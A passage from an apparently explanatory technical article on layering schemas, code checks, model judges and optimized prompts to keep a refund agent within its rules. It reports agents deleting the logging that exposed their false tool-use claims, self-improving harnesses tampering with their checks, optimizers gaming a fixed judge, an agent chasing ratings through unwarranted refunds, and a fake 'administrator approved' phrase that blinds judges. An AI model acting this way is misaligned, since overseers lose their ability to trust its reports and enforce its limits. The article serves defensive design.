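Steps 2 and 3 partly repeat each other, which protects against faults in either one. Cao and colleagues found that XGrammar sometimes accepts values that the schema forbids, and a separate check against the original schema would catch them. But if the developer mistyped a limit of 100 as 1000 in that schema, both steps would allow the larger amount.

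A better prompt reduces the work of every later layer. Suppose the company makes 100,000 refund calls a month and the judge misses 10 percent of notes that break Rule 4. With a prompt that breaks the rule in 12 percent of calls, the judge catches 10,800 bad notes and misses 1,200. With one that breaks it in 4 percent, the judge catches 3,600 and misses 400. The second prompt therefore results in 7,200 fewer staff reviews and 800 fewer leaks.

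These numbers are valid only if the judge misses the same share of leaks under both prompts, which may not be true if the optimizer used the same judge to count violations. In the extreme case, the search removes every leak the judge can detect and none of the others. The 1,200 undetected leaks remain, the measured violation rate is zero, and the judge catches nothing at run time. The company should use human labels, or at least a different judge, to measure violations during the search.

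Published experiments have measured parts of such a stack. Li's restaurant test combined a prompt with a schema mode, which made every order valid but left many of them unsafe. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested both format and policy checks on τ²-bench, where a model acting as judge found policy violations in 9.7 percent of unguarded runs. In that study, 551 calls did not fit the agent's tool interface, an error a schema can catch. Another 572 lacked authorization, for example because the customer had not confirmed a change or did not own the booking. Catching those requires checking the conversation or the database. Neither study included an optimized prompt, so neither measured the combined effect of all three methods.

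Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Shawn Ray ran a small agent through 949 simulated attacks, with one of two model judges inspecting its calls. The stricter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. In a further comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without this judge and 5 succeeded only with it. A judge's error rates on recorded calls therefore don't fully predict how safe the whole system will be. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

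### Why miss rates seldom multiply

Suppose the company adds a second judge and blocks any note that either judge flags. Each judge misses 10 percent of violations. We can multiply the two rates and expect 1 percent of violations to get past both only if the judges' errors are independent.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes that break Rule 4, 900 contain a plain leak and 100 describe a person indirectly. Each judge misses 2 percent of the plain leaks (18 notes) and 82 percent of the indirect ones (82 notes), or 10 percent overall. Even if the judges' errors are independent within each group, both judges miss about 0.4 plain leaks (900 × 0.02²) and 67.2 indirect ones (100 × 0.82²), for a combined miss rate of 6.8 percent.

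| How the two judges' errors are related | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|
| They never miss the same note | 0% |
| Independent | 1% |
| Independent, but both find indirect leaks hard | 6.8% |
| They miss exactly the same notes | 10% |

If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. For miss rates m₁ and m₂, it lies between max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) and min(m₁, m₂). Shawn Ray uses such bounds for gates with several judges. A company that has tested its judges only separately should plan for the upper bound or test them together on the same violations.

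Attackers can also cause many judges to fail at once. Shawn Ray added the same 16-token phrase, claiming that an administrator had approved the request, to the text that 11 judges read. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The test included only 35 violations, but those 8 increases were too large to be chance.

False alarms also add up. If each judge wrongly flags 5 percent of good notes, the pair flags between 5 and 10 percent, or 9.75 percent if their errors are independent.

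Giving a judge new information often helps more than adding a second judge that reads the same text. For any given information, there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate, and Shawn Ray proves that no combination of judges limited to that information can do better. A second judge may bring a weak system closer to this limit, but to lower the limit, the company has to give a judge new information, such as the customer's name and address. The judge could then check whether "number 14" is the customer's house or a neighbor's.

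### What each layer costs

The layers also differ in delay, in the number of model calls, and in whether they need the model's scores for each token:

| Layer | Delay on each request | Extra model calls | Access to token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | From almost none to about a sixth of the system's throughput | None | Required, unless the vendor offers a strict mode |
| Code validator | Milliseconds per rule, plus database lookups | None, except for retries | Not needed |
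| Model validator | The time for the judge to answer | At least one per check, plus retries | Not needed |
| Optimized prompt | Only the effect of a longer or shorter prompt | None after the search | Not needed |

The higher figure for masks comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their masks change with the state of a program and reduced throughput by an average of 17.3 percent compared with unmasked generation. The figure for code comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. More elaborate monitoring can still be quick. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a statistical model to predict whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state, and it added less than 50 milliseconds for simulated household robots and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

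Prompt optimization requires most of its computation before the prompt is used, since a search can take thousands of trial runs. It has the advantage of working with closed models, as constraint-aware CAPO does.

The judge is usually the slowest layer at run time, so the code checks should run first and only the calls that pass should go to the judge. In the refund stack, the judge's answer determines only whether the application saves the note, so the customer can get the money without waiting for that answer.

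## When prompts and agent code are rewritten

The layers in the refund stack work only while the prompt, schema and checks stay as the company wrote them. But a company may rerun its prompt optimizer every week, and some agents now edit their own instructions, tools and code. Whether a rule survives these changes depends on where the company keeps it and who or what can edit it there.

| Where the rule is | Example | Who or what can change it | Does it survive a new prompt? |
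|---|---|---|---|
| A clause in the system prompt | "Never mention other customers" | Developers and the prompt optimizer | Only if the score, a threshold or a lock protects it |
| The conversation history or the agent's memory | A manager's instruction to stop refunding one product | The software that summarizes the history, and the agent | Yes, but a summary can drop it |
| The schema or tool definition | The list of permitted actions | Developers, and an agent that can edit its tools | Yes |
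| A validator in the agent's own program | The comparison of the refund with the payment | Developers, and an agent that can edit its code | Yes |
| The payment function, on a separate server | The same comparison, made when the money moves | Developers only, if the agent has no write access | Yes |

Some rules belong higher in the table than they seem to. For example, if Anthropic's software libraries have moved a 100-dollar cap into a field's description, the cap may be only a clause in a prompt. An agent can also remove a guarantee without changing the rule if it can turn off strict mode or make a check fail open.

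### What optimizers do to a prompt's clauses

GEPA keeps a rewritten prompt if its score improves, so the rewrite can lose text or behavior that the score doesn't measure. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on competition mathematics with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The original prompt told the model to solve the problem and put its final answer in a box. GEPA's version told it to write only the boxed answer. On 250 new problems, accuracy rose from 0.852 to 0.908, and average output fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens.

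The scoring software read only the last box, so an explanation outside it did not add to the score. Removing the explanations may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the new prompt also specified how to write answers, such as using exact values instead of decimals. But the higher-scoring prompt would have given a worse answer to a student who wanted to see the working.

The missing explanations were not a safety measure, and the original prompt had no safety clause, but a refund call could lose useful information in the same way. If the metric scores only the action and the amount, a prompt that shortens every note to "Refund approved" loses no points, even though the company no longer knows whether the customer sent a photo.

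Optimized prompts also tend to grow. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a simplified version of GEPA on algebra proofs and graduate-level science questions, and the final prompts were often about twice as long as the first. Early versions mostly stated the task, while later ones added strategies for particular kinds of problem and warnings about common mistakes. The prompts' embeddings, which represent their content as lists of numbers, also drifted in a consistent direction. The study was small and did not measure whether any instruction lost its effect, which could happen because models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions rises.

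Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, came closest to testing this directly. Their main prompt asked a model to answer questions about several Wikipedia passages and set four requirements:

- Respond with a single JSON object and nothing else.
- Cite only passages that appear in the input.
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the passages do not contain enough information.
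- Keep the answer to at most 20 words.

GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad (which rewrites prompts from a model's written criticism) then optimized the prompt only for correct answers. Across this task and a similar one, the final prompt still contained a requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases.

Optimization preserved the prompt's wording better than the model's behavior. Reasoning came before the JSON object in 2.7 percent of outputs with the original prompt and in 25.7 to 62.2 percent with the optimized prompts, depending on the optimizer. When Han and Kim capped outputs at 200 tokens, as they had during the search, 13.9 to 47.0 percent of responses ended before any answer appeared. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, every response contained an answer, and compliance with the other three requirements was at most half a point worse than before.

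So three of the four requirements survived even though the score didn't measure them. The one that failed probably kept the score down, since reasoning tends to help with questions that combine several facts. Similarly, if the metric rewards short conversations, an optimizer might keep Rule 4 (no private information about other people) but weaken an instruction to ask for a photo.

Han and Kim tested only one model, and each search tried at most ten prompts. Their check for key phrases could not detect a clause that the optimizer had weakened or contradicted elsewhere in the prompt. None of the four requirements was a safety rule. No published study appears to have put a safety clause into a prompt and measured how often an optimizer removes or weakens it.

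### Rules lost from an agent's memory

Agent software also rewrites conversation history, usually by replacing the older part with a summary when a conversation grows too long. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, directly measured whether rules survive this. Chen gave seven models a rule early in a conversation, added other work, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. With the full history, no model ever complied with the request. After the software had summarized the history, the models complied in 30 percent of cases.

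The summaries often left out the rule. Of the 81 cases that a panel of model judges reviewed, the summary kept the rule in 18, and none of those led to a violation. The summary dropped the rule in the other 63, and 40 percent of those led to a violation. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

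Violations of company-specific rules rose most. Violations of a 100-dollar limit on purchases, which closely resembles Rule 2, rose by 43 percentage points. Violations of a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number did not rise, presumably because models refuse such requests without being told to. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the software never summarized. Reinserting the rule after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, also brought violations back to zero.

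An agent's behavior can also get worse when nobody has deleted anything. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past cases and the customers' ratings. The agent behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. A check on Rule 3 would have kept each refund within what the customer paid, but it could not have stopped the agent from giving refunds for kettles that worked.

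In another of their tests, an optimizer rearranged the steps of a coding agent to raise its score on ordinary programming tasks. Afterward, the agent refused only 5.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 36.3 percent. The new arrangement looked harmless. The agent made three attempts at each task and picked one, but it tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

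Some agents save successful procedures as reusable skills. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 saved some unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in later sessions that contained only harmless requests. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so ordinary use should produce fewer unsafe skills.

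### Optimizing a prompt against a fixed validator

If the judge that checks notes at run time also counts violations during the search, the optimizer may not just leave undetected leaks in place but add to them. Suppose the judge recognizes refund notes that name another customer but not notes that describe one. The original prompt and an optimized one each produce 1,000 notes:

| Prompt | Notes that name someone | Notes that describe someone | Violations measured | Violations released |
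|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Optimized | 0 | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The optimized prompt might tell the model to write "a neighbor" instead of a name. The prompt's measured violation rate is zero, but its true rate is still 4.4 percent. If the company uses the same judge at run time, the number of leaks that get past it rises from 4 to 44. Written feedback such as "the note names another customer" speeds up the search for such a prompt, but the optimizer could also find one from scores alone.

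An exact check leaves no such gap, but an optimizer can satisfy it in ways that make the output less useful. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, call this prompt hacking. In one of their examples, the task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65, which leaves a margin but changes the task. A refund prompt optimized against the 100-dollar cap might similarly forbid refunds above 50 dollars. Refunds would stay under the cap, but a customer owed 80 dollars would get too little.

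A model judge flagged 86 percent of TextGrad's prompts for hacking and 37 percent of those from PrefPO, Singhal and colleagues' own optimizer. It also flagged 12.8 percent of the original prompts, so the gap between the two optimizers is more informative than either figure. On average, TextGrad's prompts were 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. Telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes reduced its flagged share to 31 percent and the average length to 2.2 times the original. The share of prompts that passed the checks in all 20 runs also fell, from 82.4 to 75.7 percent, although with 148 prompts that drop could be due to chance.

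### Agents that edit their own checks

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and control flow. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe systems that rewrite this software to solve more tasks. They divide a harness into four editable parts, including verification, the tests an agent runs before it finishes. The systems can rewrite a validator in that part, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage, outside the isolated environment where the agent runs.

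*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) shows why the logs need protection too. The system rewrote its own code over 80 rounds and raised its score on a software-repair benchmark from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use it to reduce a model's false claims about having used its tools. One agent removed the logging that their check relied on, so the check could no longer detect the false claims. Agents tampered in this way more often when they could see the checking code.

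A refund check has the same weakness if it reads a list of earlier refunds that the agent maintains. If the agent stopped updating the list, it could refund one order twice, and both refunds would pass the check. To prevent this, the check has to read the list from the payment system.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar changes in the published records of five systems. They used a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check every round of edits for changes that falsified results, bypassed a procedure or crossed a boundary. The model flagged at least one such change in 18.3 to 84.6 percent of rounds, depending on the system. The figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine was 63.1 percent. Many of the changes persisted in the ancestry of the best-performing agent.

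Wang and colleagues define tampering by its effects, so an ordinary bug can count, and these figures don't show that agents tamper on purpose. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test on planted edits, it found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with three harmless edits would produce a false finding about 18 percent of the time, as high as the lowest of the five figures. But the planted harmless edits were built to resemble tampering, so real ones may cause fewer false alarms. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the highest rates.

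### Remedies and their limits

A developer can lock a clause by keeping it out of the text that the optimizer edits and adding it to every candidate prompt before testing. This preserves the wording, but the rest of the prompt can still lead the model to ignore it, as happened with the words "nothing else" in Han and Kim's format rule. A threshold like the one Dong and colleagues use applies to the model's behavior, as far as the company can measure it, so it makes sense to use both.

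Enforcing output requirements during prompt optimization can lower accuracy. Han and Kim tried rejecting every prompt that increased violations of any requirement on validation examples. On the Wikipedia questions, this rejected all 21 optimized candidates and eliminated the whole gain in accuracy. They also tried giving a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. With GEPA, this raised the share of outputs in strictly correct JSON from 19.2 to 73.7 percent but lowered accuracy from 53.6 to 47.4 percent. MIPROv2 never moved beyond the original prompt.

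If a rule must hold, the agent should not be able to change the check that enforces it, the check's settings, the data the check reads or the credentials for making payments. The agent must also have no other way to pay. Then, even if it rewrites all of its own code, it can only send a request, which the check accepts or rejects. A mask needs a second check behind it, because an agent that controls its own model calls could call the model without the mask.

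Isolating a check from an agent keeps the agent from editing it but doesn't fix the check's errors. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that never has access to its scoring code and whose unusually large gains are held for review. Even so, two of the operator-written verifiers remained exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them.

A held-out validator can reveal such gaps. After the search, the company tests the chosen prompt with a different judge or with human readers, whose verdicts the optimizer has never used. Human readers would probably find most of the 44 leaks in the table above. But if the company passes those findings back to the optimizer and searches again, the held-out validator is no longer an independent test.

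Repeated use of the same examples has a similar effect. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a fixed set of examples. With one model, the score on those 100 examples rose from 0.620 to 0.776, but the edited document scored 0.789 on 500 new questions, below the original prompt's 0.822.

A statistical certificate covers only one prompt, so every change to the prompt requires new tests. Certifying a prompt to a violation rate of at most 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, takes 299 test conversations without a violation. If the company changes the prompt every week and wants 95 percent confidence that all 52 certificates in a year are correct, each one requires 692 conversations without a violation, or about 36,000 for the year. Changing the model can also eliminate the gains from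 optimization. In Pandey and colleagues' experiments, prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than the better of two handwritten prompts.

A new prompt can invalidate an unchanged judge's certificate, because the agent may now produce violations of a kind the judge misses more often. The payment function's comparison of refund and price doesn't need to be tested on a new sample, because it gives the same result for a 90-dollar refund on a 60-dollar kettle whichever prompt led to the request.
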